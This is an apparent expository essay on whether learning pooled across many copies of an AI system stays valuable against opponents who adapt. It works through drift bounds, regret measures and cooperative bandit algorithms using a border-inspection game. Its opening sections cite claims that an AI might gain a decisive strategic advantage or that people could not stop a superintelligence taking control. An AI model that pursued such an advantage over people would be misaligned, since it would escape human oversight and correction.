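# Whether learning pooled across many AI copies keeps its value when opponents adapt

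## Shared experience, adapting opponents and the question between them

A trained AI system is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. An operator can load the same file onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running copy is an instance, and one system may have a million instances working at once, each dealing with different people and problems. Pooled learning means combining the experience of many instances so that each can use what the others learned. The operator can share a lesson through the weights by training the model on one instance's experience, so that every instance that loads the new file has the lesson. Instances can also share lessons through records, such as notes or logs in a common store that others read before they act.

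### The claim

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, gave the simplest form of the argument for pooled learning. Thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Analog hardware, which is how Hinton thinks of brains, can pass on knowledge only by imitation, which is slow. In June 2025, in the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he put the digital advantage in sharing information at a factor of millions. He also wrote in 2023 that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that tried to take control.

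The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the same observation to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025). He imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with copies replacing all 30,000 middle managers. A central model, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Patel expects such firms to grow and improve at unprecedented speed. He thinks the first of them would not inevitably take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans still need correction from profit and loss in a real market. He gives the essay as a whole only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

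The largest version of the claim uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as a lead in technology and other things large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Under that definition, a lead that works only until opponents change their behaviour would not qualify. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on circumstances, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be far from sufficient today.

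Writers who expect AI to confer such an advantage often have hardware in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine in which the advantage comes from novel weapons and other military technology that advanced AI leads to. Pooled learning would be a different route, in which an AI system's instances would gather more experience than any rival can and share every lesson, so the system as a whole would outlearn its competitors.

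Patel has since come to doubt part of this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still expects agents to do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, but with diminishing returns. He expects the first thousand consulting agents to each learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less, and he wonders whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. These diminishing returns would set in even if nothing reacted to the agents. He also expects rival laboratories to copy any breakthrough quickly.

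### The objection

Much of the world does react. A court that sees the same argument in a thousand filings may rule on it, and the ruling changes which arguments win. A firm that keeps losing customers to a rival's pricing changes its prices. An army reroutes its convoys after an ambush, and a regulator closes a loophole that many people have started to use. In each case, data that were accurate when somebody gathered them became inaccurate at least partly because somebody acted on them.

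Hinton's example leaves out adapting opponents, because a dataset stays the same however many copies read it. Patel comes closer to including them when he has mega-Sundar ask how the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, would respond if Google bought eBay, and then simulate three years of market dynamics to find out. He treats the regulator's response as something to forecast, which is harder when the regulator knows it is facing such a firm and has begun to handle its mergers differently.

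Researchers on multiagent learning, the study of several learners in one environment, call a contest non-stationary when the best action, or the process that produces the data, changes over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the central problem as finding the best reply to the others' behaviour when that reply changes because the others are adapting too. Most of what theorists can prove about a single learner assumes that the best reply stays fixed. One of the survey's examples is wildlife and fishery protection, where attackers change their behaviour so that the guards can't predict it. According to the survey, ordinary single-agent methods are enough if the opponents are not learning, even if they act partly at random.

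So the objection applies only when an opponent is learning, and it alone doesn't establish how quickly a lesson loses its value. If the opponent takes ten years to adjust, the lesson can stay useful for those ten years.

### Two gates and three kinds of lesson

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a border crossing has two gates, North and South. Every night a smuggler brings one load through one of them, and an inspector chooses one gate to check because she doesn't have time to check both. If they choose the same gate, she catches the smuggler and scores 1. Otherwise she scores 0. The smuggler loses whatever she gains.

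*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces this family of games to Cold War work on arms-control treaties, where one side wants to cheat in secret and the other has a limited number of inspections. Later authors adapted the models to customs services that use one or two patrol boats to catch a smuggler.

If an instance of one AI system took the inspector's place at each of a thousand such crossings, and all of them wrote to a shared log, the log would gain as many observations in one night as a lone inspector would collect in almost three years. The value of those observations depends on what they are about.

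Some lessons concern facts that no opponent can change. For example, the South gate is too narrow for a large lorry, and lead looks a certain way on a scanner. Once one instance establishes such a fact, every instance can rely on it indefinitely, even if a smuggler learns that they know it.

Other observations concern an opponent's present habits. For example, the smuggler at one crossing uses North on seven nights out of ten. Knowing this is valuable only while he keeps doing it, and he has a reason to stop once he has been caught repeatedly.

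The log may also show how opponents change. For example, smugglers who lose a load at one gate may switch to the other for about a week. An instance that has learned this pattern can watch South before the switch appears in any data.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions formally. They separate the dynamics of the environment from an opponent's policy (the rule by which he currently picks his actions), and both from what they call a policy generating function, which maps everything the opponent has observed so far to the policy he adopts next. A learner who knew that function completely could predict every future habit, but a learner can observe it only on histories that have occurred. A smuggler who switches gates after a catch has shown how he treats inspectors who do not expect the switch. If he then finds an inspector waiting for him at South three times in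 a row, the log does not cover that situation, and he may do something new. Lessons about how opponents change should therefore outlast lessons about their habits, but they are less permanent than facts about the environment, such as a gate's width.

Sorting the log is a separate problem, because one entry can have several explanations. "Caught at North, 3 a.m., false floor" might reflect the only place a certain vehicle can hide a load, one smuggler's routine, or his reaction to last week's catch.

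### Drift, and opponents who react

Drift is how much the process that produces the data changes per unit of time. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, study a learner whose observations come from a probability distribution that may shift a little at every step. If the smuggler's chance of using North changes by at most one percentage point a night, the chance thirty nights ago may differ from tonight's by as much as thirty points. Older records reduce the noise in an estimate by adding observations, but they can also bias it towards the smuggler's past behaviour. Mazzetto and Upfal call these two sources of error statistical error and drift error, and the learner has to balance them when deciding how many older records to use.

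Drift measures how much the process changes, but not why. To describe the cause, theorists distinguish two types of opponent. An oblivious opponent fixes his moves without regard to what the learner does. For example, the smuggler might list his gates for the whole year on the first of January and stick to the list. He may make the list as difficult for the inspector as he can, and his choices may drift over the year, but nothing she does will change them. An adaptive opponent chooses each move based on what the learner has done before, for example by going wherever she has checked less often.

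### Regret

A learner's performance is usually measured by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best single action in hindsight would have done against the same opponent moves. Suppose that over 100 nights the smuggler used North 60 times and South 40 times, and the inspector made 45 catches. If she had stood at North every night, she would have made 60, so her regret is 15.

That figure makes sense if the smuggler was working from a list. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) showed why it loses much of its meaning if he reacts to the inspector. The comparison then assumes something impossible, that the opponent responds to the learner's actual choices while the learner makes different ones. Suppose the smuggler always picks the gate with fewer checks so far, and North when they are level. An inspector who stood at North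 every night would have caught him only on the first night. Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret instead, which compares the learner with a fixed alternative and accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to that alternative. By this measure, the inspector with 45 catches did 44 better than the best fixed gate, although her ordinary regret suggests that she did badly.

The standard of comparison matters a good deal for pooled learning, because a shared log records how opponents responded to the instances' past behavior. Estimating how different behavior would have fared means accounting for responses that nobody has observed.

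### Best responses and what they expose

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opposing strategy. If a smuggler uses North on 70% of nights, the best response is to check North every night, which catches him 70% of the time. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) point out in *StratFormer*, a paper on a poker-playing agent, that a best response gains the most from a known opponent but is highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong. If the smuggler switches entirely to South, the catch rate falls to zero.

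The inspector has a safe alternative. If she tosses a coin each night she catches him half the time, whatever he does. The gates game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and in a two-player zero-sum game a strategy that guarantees the value of the game in this way is an equilibrium strategy. The value here is 0.5. Exploitability, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it, is the difference between that value and the worst a strategy can do. For an inspector who checks North with probability p, the worst case is a smuggler who always uses the less-guarded gate, so

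exploitability = 0.5 − min(p, 1 − p).

The coin has an exploitability of 0, checking North on 80% of nights has 0.3, and always checking North has 0.5, the most possible.

The coin is safe, but against the smuggler with the 70% habit it makes 20 fewer catches in every 100 nights than always checking North. Whether the inspector should try for those extra catches depends on how long the habit lasts. If the smuggler keeps it for a while and then moves to South for good, and the inspector never notices, always checking North beats the coin only when the habit lasts for more than five-sevenths of the contest. A larger pool of records can establish the 70% sooner and more precisely, but it can't make the habit last longer.

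### When both sides can lose

Most dealings with courts, firms and regulators are general-sum, meaning one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so both can gain or lose together. The simplest inspection game in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' paper is also general-sum. Each cell lists the individual's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
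| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

When the inspector inspects someone who complies, the inspector loses 1 and the individual gains nothing. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side would always gain by switching. In equilibrium both randomise, with the individual violating a quarter of the time and the inspector inspecting two-thirds of the time.

A heavier penalty then reduces inspections but not violations, a result the paper credits to Tsebelis, who brought inspection games to criminal justice. When the violator's loss rises from 1 to 4, in equilibrium he still violates a quarter of the time, while the inspector inspects one-third of the time instead of two-thirds. Once both sides had adjusted to the new penalty, years of pooled records on how often inspectors turn up would no longer match the current rate, even though nobody's character or aims had changed.

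An opponent who learns does not always harm the inspector in such games. She can never gain from letting the smuggler discover her strategy in a zero-sum game, but *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers a version in which detection harms both sides. If the inspector can commit to her mixed strategy in that version, the other party acts legally as long as any inspections remain. However, the safe option is weaker in such a version, because the guarantees behind equilibrium play mean less outside two-player zero-sum games, as *Student of Games* (2021) notes in presenting an algorithm for many different games. An AI system dealing with several firms and a regulator at once may have no safe option equivalent to the coin.

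## How fast lessons go out of date, and what more instances change

A smuggler may move from North to South over a few months because the road to North has got worse, not because of anything the inspector did. Against an oblivious opponent like this, the learner's loss depends on how fast the smuggler changes and how many records the learner can gather in the meantime. Adding instances changes only the number of records.

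Relying on old data can raise costs even when there is no opponent. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, used data on emergency department visits in New York City to simulate a hospital that decides each week how many nurses to schedule. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as relying on the previous week alone. But using only the newest data also has a drawback, because a single week is a small sample.

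### Too few records, or too many old ones

Suppose a learner sees one observation a day and estimates the opponent's present behaviour from its window of the last r observations. In Mazzetto and Upfal's analysis, the learner has to balance a statistical error of about √(v/r) against a drift error of at most about rD, where D is the drift per day.

Here v is the complexity of what the learner is trying to learn. For yes-or-no rules, it is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that rules of that kind can sort in every possible way. A single habit, such as how often the smuggler uses North, has a v of roughly 1. A rule that also depends on the hour, the vehicle and the weather has a larger v and takes more records to learn.

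Quadrupling the window r halves the statistical error but quadruples the drift error. The two errors balance when r is on the order of (v/D²)^(1/3), and the total error is then on the order of (vD)^(1/3). If the opponent changes eight times as fast, the lowest achievable error doubles.

No method can improve on this law in the worst case. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) considers a learner that estimates how often each of k outcomes occurs. The paper cites a matching lower bound showing that, for any algorithm, some pattern of drift within the permitted limits forces an error of order (kD)^(1/3). More records keep reducing the error toward zero only when nothing drifts.

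### What a thousand instances gain

Mazzetto and Upfal allow only one observation per step. Now suppose N instances each add one independent observation a day, all about the same drifting habit. A window of h days then holds Nh records, and the oldest is still only h days old. The rest of this calculation is a derivation from their bound, and they do not state it themselves. The error becomes

error = √(v/(Nh)) + hD.

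Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

best window = (v/(4ND²))^(1/3)

smallest error = 3(vD/(4N))^(1/3).

Suppose v = 1 and D = 0.001 per day, so the smuggler's chance of using North changes by at most 0.1 percentage points a day.

| Instances | Best window | Records in the window | Error | Error if lessons arrive 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 days | 63 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
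| 1,000 | 6.3 days | 6,300 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 hours | 630,000 | 0.0019 | 0.032 |

With an error of 0.19, the estimate of the smuggler's chance may be off by 19 percentage points, which is enough to pick the wrong gate. The published bound leaves out constant factors, and rD overstates the drift error when drift is steady, because the average record is only half as old as the oldest. The ratios between the rows are therefore more reliable than the entries.

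Drift makes pooled learning more valuable in one respect. If the smuggler never changed, a lone instance could match a thousand instances by working longer, since a thousand days of its own records would be as good as one day of theirs. With drift, working longer stops helping after 63 days, so the lone instance's error stays at about 0.19, while the thousand reach 0.019.

But each instance adds less than it would against a fixed target. With a fixed target and the same number of days, a thousand instances would cut the error by a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand. With drift, the factor is only 10, the cube root, and another tenfold improvement takes a million instances in total. Patel expected diminishing returns because later instances would see little that was new. Here returns diminish even though every record is fresh and independent, because a larger pool has to shorten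 its window to benefit fully from its size.

For a given v, the error depends only on the ratio D/N, so an opponent who changes N times faster cancels the whole gain from N instances. If a larger deployment made opponents change faster, it would lose part of its advantage. To cancel the gain from a thousand instances, the smuggler would need a drift of 1 per day, enough to go from always using North to never using it within a day. The pool's best window would then be about an hour and a half, and its error would be back at 0.19. That drift would be very fast for one smuggler's habit, but perhaps not for prices in an online market.

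Complexity enters the formula in the same way as drift. A thousand instances can learn something a thousand times as complex as a lone instance can, with the same error. An operator could use the extra records to learn a separate habit for each hour and type of vehicle, but would know each habit no better than a lone inspector knows her smuggler's overall preference.

Two published bounds agree with this scaling. Huang and Wang let the learner collect a batch of independent samples each period. For problems in which the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, their bound on the average loss contains a term proportional to the ratio of drift to batch size, raised to the two-thirds power, which is the square of the cube root above. Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues (2026) study a server that combines data from many drifting sources in *Beyond Aggregate Drift*. If the sources are equally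 noisy, report equally often and drift equally fast, their bound for a single window shared by all sources falls with the cube root of the number of sources.

### The delay before lessons arrive

A lesson also has to reach the instances that will use it. If every record is t days old before any instance can act on it, the opponent has had t more days to change, and the error becomes

3(vD/(4N))^(1/3) + tD.

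The best window stays the same. The new term does not contain N, so adding instances cannot reduce it. Even with an unlimited pool, the error would still be tD.

The delay depends on how the operator shares lessons. An entry in a common log can reach every instance within minutes, but a lesson stored in the weights has to wait for training and release. Suppose training takes 30 days and the operator releases new weights every 90 days. The newest lessons in the model are then 30 days old on the day of release and 120 days old just before the next one. At a drift of 0.001 per day, the delay term rises from 0.03 to 0.12 over that period. Even 0.03 is more than the 0.019 that a thousand instances would achieve without the delay.

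With a sharing delay of about 170 days, the thousand instances do no better than one instance that acts on its own notes immediately. Adding 999,000 instances would reduce the error by 0.017, the same as cutting the delay by 17 days. For an operator that already has a large pool, faster sharing may well be cheaper than adding instances.

Both published bounds include drift terms that more data does not reduce. Huang and Wang's bound has a separate term for total drift over the contest, which larger batches do not change. This fits their set-up, in which the learner must choose before it sees the current period's samples and so is always one period behind. In Dorn and colleagues' bound, one term is the average drift of the sources multiplied by the time the server takes to compute and report an answer. If records are already old when they arrive, the bound adds another term, their age multiplied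 by the drift. Adding more sources of the same kind does not reduce either term.

### Finding the window without knowing the drift

The formulas assume that the learner knows D, but it rarely does. A lone inspector cannot measure D directly, because each night gives her only one observation of a probability that may change by the next night. According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), most programs for detecting drift leave the user to tune the window's length.

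Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a good window without estimating the drift. It starts with the latest observation and, at each step, compares the distribution of the last r records with that of the last 2r. If the two differ by no more than four times an allowance for sampling noise, it doubles the window. If they differ by more, the older half must come from a time when conditions were substantially different, so the algorithm stops and uses the last r records.

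Suppose the noise allowance is 1/√r. The latest 1,600 records put the smuggler at North 70% of the time, and the latest 3,200 put him there 68% of the time. The gap is 2 percentage points and the limit is 10, so the algorithm accepts the longer window. The latest 6,400 records put him there 55% of the time. The gap is now 13 points and the limit is about 7, so the algorithm stops at 3,200. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound that any window length gives, apart from a very slowly growing term.

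A lone inspector with 32 records would have a limit of 71 points in this test and would miss almost any change. A thousand instances collect enough records in a few nights to detect a moderate one. Mazzetto and Upfal also cite earlier work showing that a learner with several samples from each time step can estimate the drift and weight its records accordingly. A pool of instances that face the same habit gets several samples every night, so it could use this approach.

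Huang and Wang use a similar test for batches of data, choosing the longest window that does not perform significantly worse than any shorter window on that shorter window's data. In the nurse-staffing simulations, this method cut costs by 3% to 64%, depending on the method it was compared with.

Some opponents keep one routine for months and then switch to another. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on everything it has ever seen with one that starts afresh at each switch. Old experience gives the first learner a head start on the new routine, but it may also leave a lasting bias towards the old ones. If it does, the learner that starts afresh does better overall once the new routine lasts longer than a critical duration. In the paper's tests with controlled drift, an algorithm with an intermediate window beat both learners.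 A large pool can learn a new routine from scratch quickly, so it benefits less from the head start and should generally be readier to drop old records than a lone instance.

### How much change a learner can survive

Drift per day is a convenient measure when an opponent changes steadily. Many opponents change in bursts, and for them it helps to add up the change over the whole contest. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced a variation budget for this purpose. For each pair of consecutive periods, they take the largest change in the loss from any action, and the budget caps the sum of these changes.

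They also use a stricter measure called dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action in each period. Suppose the smuggler uses only North for the first half of a year and only South for the second. The best single gate catches him on half the nights, so an inspector who does as well has zero ordinary regret. Her dynamic regret is half a year's catches, because she could have caught him every night by switching gates when he did.

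Besbes and colleagues prove that if the budget grows in proportion to time, dynamic regret does too in the worst case, whatever method the learner uses. They also prove that if the budget grows more slowly than time, some methods bring the average regret per period down to zero. For a broad class of problems, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T periods with budget B grows as B^(1/3)T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives (B/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average drift, which is the same law as before.

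When an opponent keeps drifting at a constant rate, its budget of change grows in proportion to time. Against the smuggler in the example, the daily errors of one instance add up to about 69 over a year, and those of a pool of a thousand instances to about 7. The pool accumulates as much error in the second year as in the first, and it has to keep gathering records just to stay that accurate. A fact about the scanner or the width of a gate doesn't need this constant updating.

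Besbes and colleagues reach these rates by taking an algorithm that performs well against the best single action and restarting it at regular intervals with almost no memory. Like a window, the interval must be long enough for the algorithm to learn but short enough that the best single action doesn't fall too far behind the opponent. The analysis also holds if the opponent picks each change after seeing what the learner did, as long as the changes stay within the budget. The limit on losses depends on the total amount of change, which an adaptive opponent may have no reason to keep small.

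A budget can be too pessimistic because it counts every change the same way. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) applies the budget to learners who see the payoff only of the action they take, and it illustrates the same total change of 3 spread over the whole contest or packed into its first third. An opponent who settles down after an early upheaval should be easier to learn. Huang and Wang account for this by counting the stretches of time in which the target moves too little to be distinguished from noise. In one of their examples, all the change comes early and the target then stays still. Over 10,000 periods, ignoring constants and logarithms, their count gives a bound of about 100, while the total amount of change gives about 460. Tiny movements back and forth can add up to the same total and still count as a single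 stretch.

Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, go further and count only the times the best action changes. If the smuggler's use of North varies between 60% and 90%, the inspector should check North throughout, and she loses nothing by ignoring the variation. With K actions, T periods and S changes of the best action, their algorithm has a dynamic regret of about √(KT(S + 1)), apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't require S in advance. For two gates, 1,000 nights and three changes, that is roughly 89 catches. A bound that counted a change in the smuggler's habits every night would exceed the number of nights, so it would give no useful limit on her losses.

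The result assumes an oblivious opponent, meaning one who doesn't react to what the inspectors do. A smuggler whose habits change for unrelated reasons may stay on the same side of 50% for years, but one who is trying to avoid inspectors will make exactly the changes that alter which gate is best to inspect.

### A separate window for each source

So far every instance has faced the same habit. In a real pool, the smuggler at one crossing may change his routine every week, while the smuggler at another may not have changed his in ten years. No single window suits both, because one short enough to drop misleading evidence about the first smuggler also drops good evidence about the second.

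Dorn and colleagues showed in October 2026 how to give each source its own window. The best length is proportional to the square root of

(weight × noise) / (arrival rate × drift),

where the weight is the source's importance in the overall objective and noise means the variance of its data. Other things being equal, a source that drifts a hundred times faster should have a window one-tenth as long. A source that does not drift keeps its whole history. Its noise then fades as records accumulate, whereas under a common window it would add to the error permanently. If the steady source contributes seven times as much sampling uncertainty as the drifting one, using a common window doubles the bound on the long-run error.

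They tested the rule on temperature data from three American weather stations: one in a desert, one on the coast and one in northern Alaska during the December polar night, when there is no daily cycle. The rule set windows of 33 minutes for the desert and 77 minutes for the coast, and used the full history for Alaska. This cut the error by 52% compared with a single window shared by all the stations, which the researchers had tuned on separate data. In July, when the sun rises at all three stations and their cycles are more alike, the rule cut the error by 11%.

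A second test used synthetic records from twelve clinics, with changes in the patient mix that followed real influenza and COVID-19 figures. Compared with the best common window, separate windows reduced the error by 33% with exact optimisation and by 16% with the paper's faster algorithm. The rule kept about a week of data for an urban emergency department and all the data for four specialised clinics. It discarded too much data in paediatrics and primary care, where keeping the full history worked better because the drift was seasonal and last winter's records were useful again this winter. The same exception would apply to a smuggler who uses different routes in summer and winter.

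Separate windows do not help if the operator still uses one model for sources that have come to differ. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which models identify the type of building or land use in satellite images. The mix of buildings changed quickly in Africa but slowly in the world as a whole, so the worldwide average hid the change. After a large shift in 2014, a model trained on the global data was right 48% of the time in Africa and 66% elsewhere. The paper's method groups sources that currently behave alike and trains one model per group. Its overall accuracy on this dataset was 64%, compared with 58% for the best existing method.

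To measure the gain from pooling, N should therefore count only the instances that face the same thing. If a thousand crossings involve fifty types of smuggler, with twenty crossings each and nothing in common between types, the error in the earlier example is about 0.07 instead of 0.019, even if the operator sorts the crossings correctly.

### When records repeat each other

The calculations also assume that a thousand records are a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Mazzetto and Upfal, Huang and Wang, and Dorn and colleagues assume independent samples. So does *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), in which several agents face the same changing choices and their rewards are independent across agents and over time.

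Real records often overlap. If one gang runs the smugglers at all thousand crossings and picks a single gate for everybody each evening, a night's thousand entries contain one observation of the gang's habits. In milder cases, a standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent records that would be worth as much as N correlated ones:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two records from the same night. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand instances are worth about 91, and the error in the example rises from 0.019 to 0.042. A million instances are worth just under 100, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Beyond the first few thousand, further instances then add almost nothing. Correlation does have one use. If the gang sends its loads at different hours, the first catch of the night tells every later inspector where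 to look, provided the log reaches them in time.

Correlation between one day and the next can also lead a learner to mistake a lasting change for noise. Dorn and colleagues found this when they replayed the December temperatures in their recorded order. Their first test had treated day-to-day weather as independent noise around a fixed daily cycle, but real cold spells last for days. The rule still prescribed the full history for the Alaskan station, although the useful memory there turned out to be less than an hour. In each of the ten years, it did worse than a common window tuned on the other nine. When they counted persistent weather as drift, the prescribed window for Alaska fell to about 67 minutes, and the rule matched the tuned window. Similarly, if a smuggler avoids North for a week because his usual driver is ill, an inspector who averages that week into a year of records will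 spend most of that week at the wrong gate.

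## What sharing guarantees against a worst-case opponent

The error formulas for a drifting smuggler depend on a limit to how far his habits can change in one night. Without that limit, yesterday's records may be useless tonight. The inspector can still guarantee low regret, because regret compares her with the best single action in hindsight, and no single action is likely to do very well against an opponent who changes constantly.

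### Many instances facing the same losses

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds. Every action has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round, and the learner sees only the loss of the action it picked. For example, suppose contraband passes through some of a border crossing's 100 lanes each night, and an inspector can search only one lane. Her loss is 0 if she finds contraband and 1 if she doesn't, and she never learns what passed through the other 99.

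In the worst-case version, the opponent fills in a table of losses before the contest starts, with a row for each night and a column for each lane. He may know the inspector's method and choose the table that is worst for it, but he can't predict her random choices. If her method had no randomness, he could work out which lane she would search each night and keep that lane clear.

The lowest regret that a lone learner can guarantee is of order √(KT), as Bar-On and Mansour note in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). With K = 100 lanes and T = 10,000 nights, that is about 1,000 catches, ignoring constant factors. A learner with full information, who sees every lane's loss after choosing, can guarantee regret of order √(T ln K), which is about 215 catches on the same basis.

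Pooled learning can take a learner from the first figure towards the second. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, studied N agents that work on the same bandit problem and pass messages over a network. In the border example, N instances work at N crossings, and each night one gang uses the same lane numbers at every crossing. Instances that search different lanes then see different entries in the same row of the table.

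Their algorithm, Exp3-Coop, extends a standard method for a lone learner called Exp3. Each instance keeps a weight for every action, and all the weights start at 1. In each round, every instance does the following:

1. It draws an action at random, with probabilities proportional to its weights.
2. It observes its loss and sends its neighbours in the network the action, the loss and the probabilities it used. It also forwards other instances' messages until they are d rounds old. A message takes one round to cross each link.
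3. It estimates the loss that each action had d rounds ago. If no instance within d links chose the action in that round, the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is the actual loss divided by the probability that at least one of those instances would choose the action.
4. It multiplies each action's weight by e^(−η × estimate), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. Actions with high estimated losses become less likely.

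The division in the third step makes up for the rounds in which nobody tried an action. Suppose lane 7 has a loss of 1. A lone inspector who searches each lane with probability 0.01 will estimate lane 7's loss at 100 on the nights she searches it and at 0 on all the others. Her estimate is right on average but very noisy. If 100 instances choose with the same probabilities, at least one of them searches lane 7 on 63% of nights, and the estimate on those nights is only 1.6. Each instance needs the others' probabilities to calculate this, so the messages include them.

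Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the average regret per instance is at most of order

√((d + 1 + (K/N)a) T ln K).

Here a is the size of the largest group of instances in which no two are within d links of each other. If every instance can reach every other in time, a is 1. In a line of six instances with d = 2, a is 2. If no messages pass, a equals N, so (K/N)a is K and adding instances brings no benefit.

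### What more instances add

With 100 lanes, 10,000 nights and direct links between all instances, so that d and a are both 1, the bounds are as follows.

| Learner | Regret, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| One instance alone, best possible method | 1,000 |
| 10 instances | 740 |
| 100 instances | 370 |
| 1,000 instances | 310 |
| 1,000,000 instances | 300 |
| Full information | 215 |

The comparison is rough because the missing constants differ between rows, but it shows that most of the gain arrives by the time there are as many instances as lanes. Going from 1,000 instances to a million adds almost nothing here, whereas a thousandfold increase in the pool always cut the error by a factor of ten against a drifting smuggler.

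The maximum gain from sharing depends on the number of actions, K. The ratio between the two limits is √(K/ln K), which is about 1.7 for two gates, 4.7 for 100 lanes and 270 for a million hiding places. In this setting, a large pool can therefore offer little to an operator choosing between two gates but a great deal to one searching a million hiding places.

Delay can cancel the gain from sharing. The term d + 1 remains even with an unlimited number of instances, and at a delay of about 21 rounds the bound for the pool is back at 1,000, so an instance would do as well learning alone. In a sparse network, where messages need many rounds to spread, an operator can set d to about √K. This gives a regret of order K^(1/4)√(T ln K) for any connected network, which is lower than a lone learner's once K is large enough.

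The bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues covers only the average instance, so a few badly connected instances could do much worse. Bar-On and Mansour proved a similar bound for every individual instance. In their method, a few well-connected instances learn and the rest copy those instances' probabilities, which resembles sharing lessons through the weights.

Sharing cannot take a pool past the full-information limit because the instances together see at most one complete row of the table each night. That row includes what the other lanes would have earned that night, but it may be unrelated to the next night's row.

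A gang that tosses a coin for every lane each night shows how this works. Jia, Frazier and Kallus (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, outline the standard argument. Every method makes about 5,000 catches in 10,000 nights, whatever it knows about earlier nights. But some lanes will have had more contraband than others by chance, and the luckiest of the 100 will typically finish about 125 catches ahead of the average. In hindsight the inspector should have searched that lane every night, and no number of instances could have identified it in advance. (The figure of 215 is higher because it leaves out a constant.)

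If each lane instead has a fixed chance of carrying contraband, more instances keep helping for much longer. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a lower bound of order √(AT/m) + √A for A actions and m agents, and an algorithm that comes close to it. For a million agents in the example, the bound is about 11. Part of the difference arises because the comparison here is with the lane that has the best underlying chance, not one that happened to be lucky. The rest arises because the chances are fixed, so old records stay useful.

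Exp3-Coop's guarantee depends on two assumptions. All instances must face the same losses, and the losses must not depend on what the instances do.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) drops the first assumption. Each agent sees losses from its own table, and the group tries to find the action with the lowest average loss across all tables. The agents keep their probabilities fixed for a block of rounds while they exchange messages and average their estimates, then use the results in a later block. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee has two parts. The first is √(KT/N), which falls as the number of agents grows. The second comes from communication and is of order √T times a factor that is larger when messages spread slowly. Adding agents does not reduce this second part unless it also makes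 messages spread faster.

This result gives an operator the best common action, which may be a poor choice at a crossing where the local gang behaves differently from the others. Qiu and colleagues also keep the second assumption, that the opponent is oblivious.

### Opponents that remember

Now suppose that a freight company decides how to treat the customs service based on where the inspector searches its lorries on the first night. If she searches at the North gate, the company permanently withholds its records from her, and she loses 1 on every later night. If she searches at South, it cooperates and she loses nothing. She would have lost nothing by always using South, but she couldn't have known that before her first choice.

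Arora and colleagues used essentially this example in 2012 to prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adaptive opponent with unlimited memory. Policy regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. The opponent in their proof knows the learner's method and picks an action that the method has some probability p above zero of choosing first. If the learner opens with that action, the opponent punishes the learner in every later round, and otherwise never does. The learner's expected policy regret is then about p times the number of rounds. With two gates, the learner must have at least a one-half probability of opening with one of them, so over 10,000 nights the opponent can impose an expected policy regret of about 5,000.

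Her ordinary regret is zero, because after the first night both gates give her the same loss. More feedback would not help her, because if another instance checked the other gate every night and reported back, it would find a loss of 1 there too. She would need to know what the company would have done after a different first night, and nobody in this contest can observe that.

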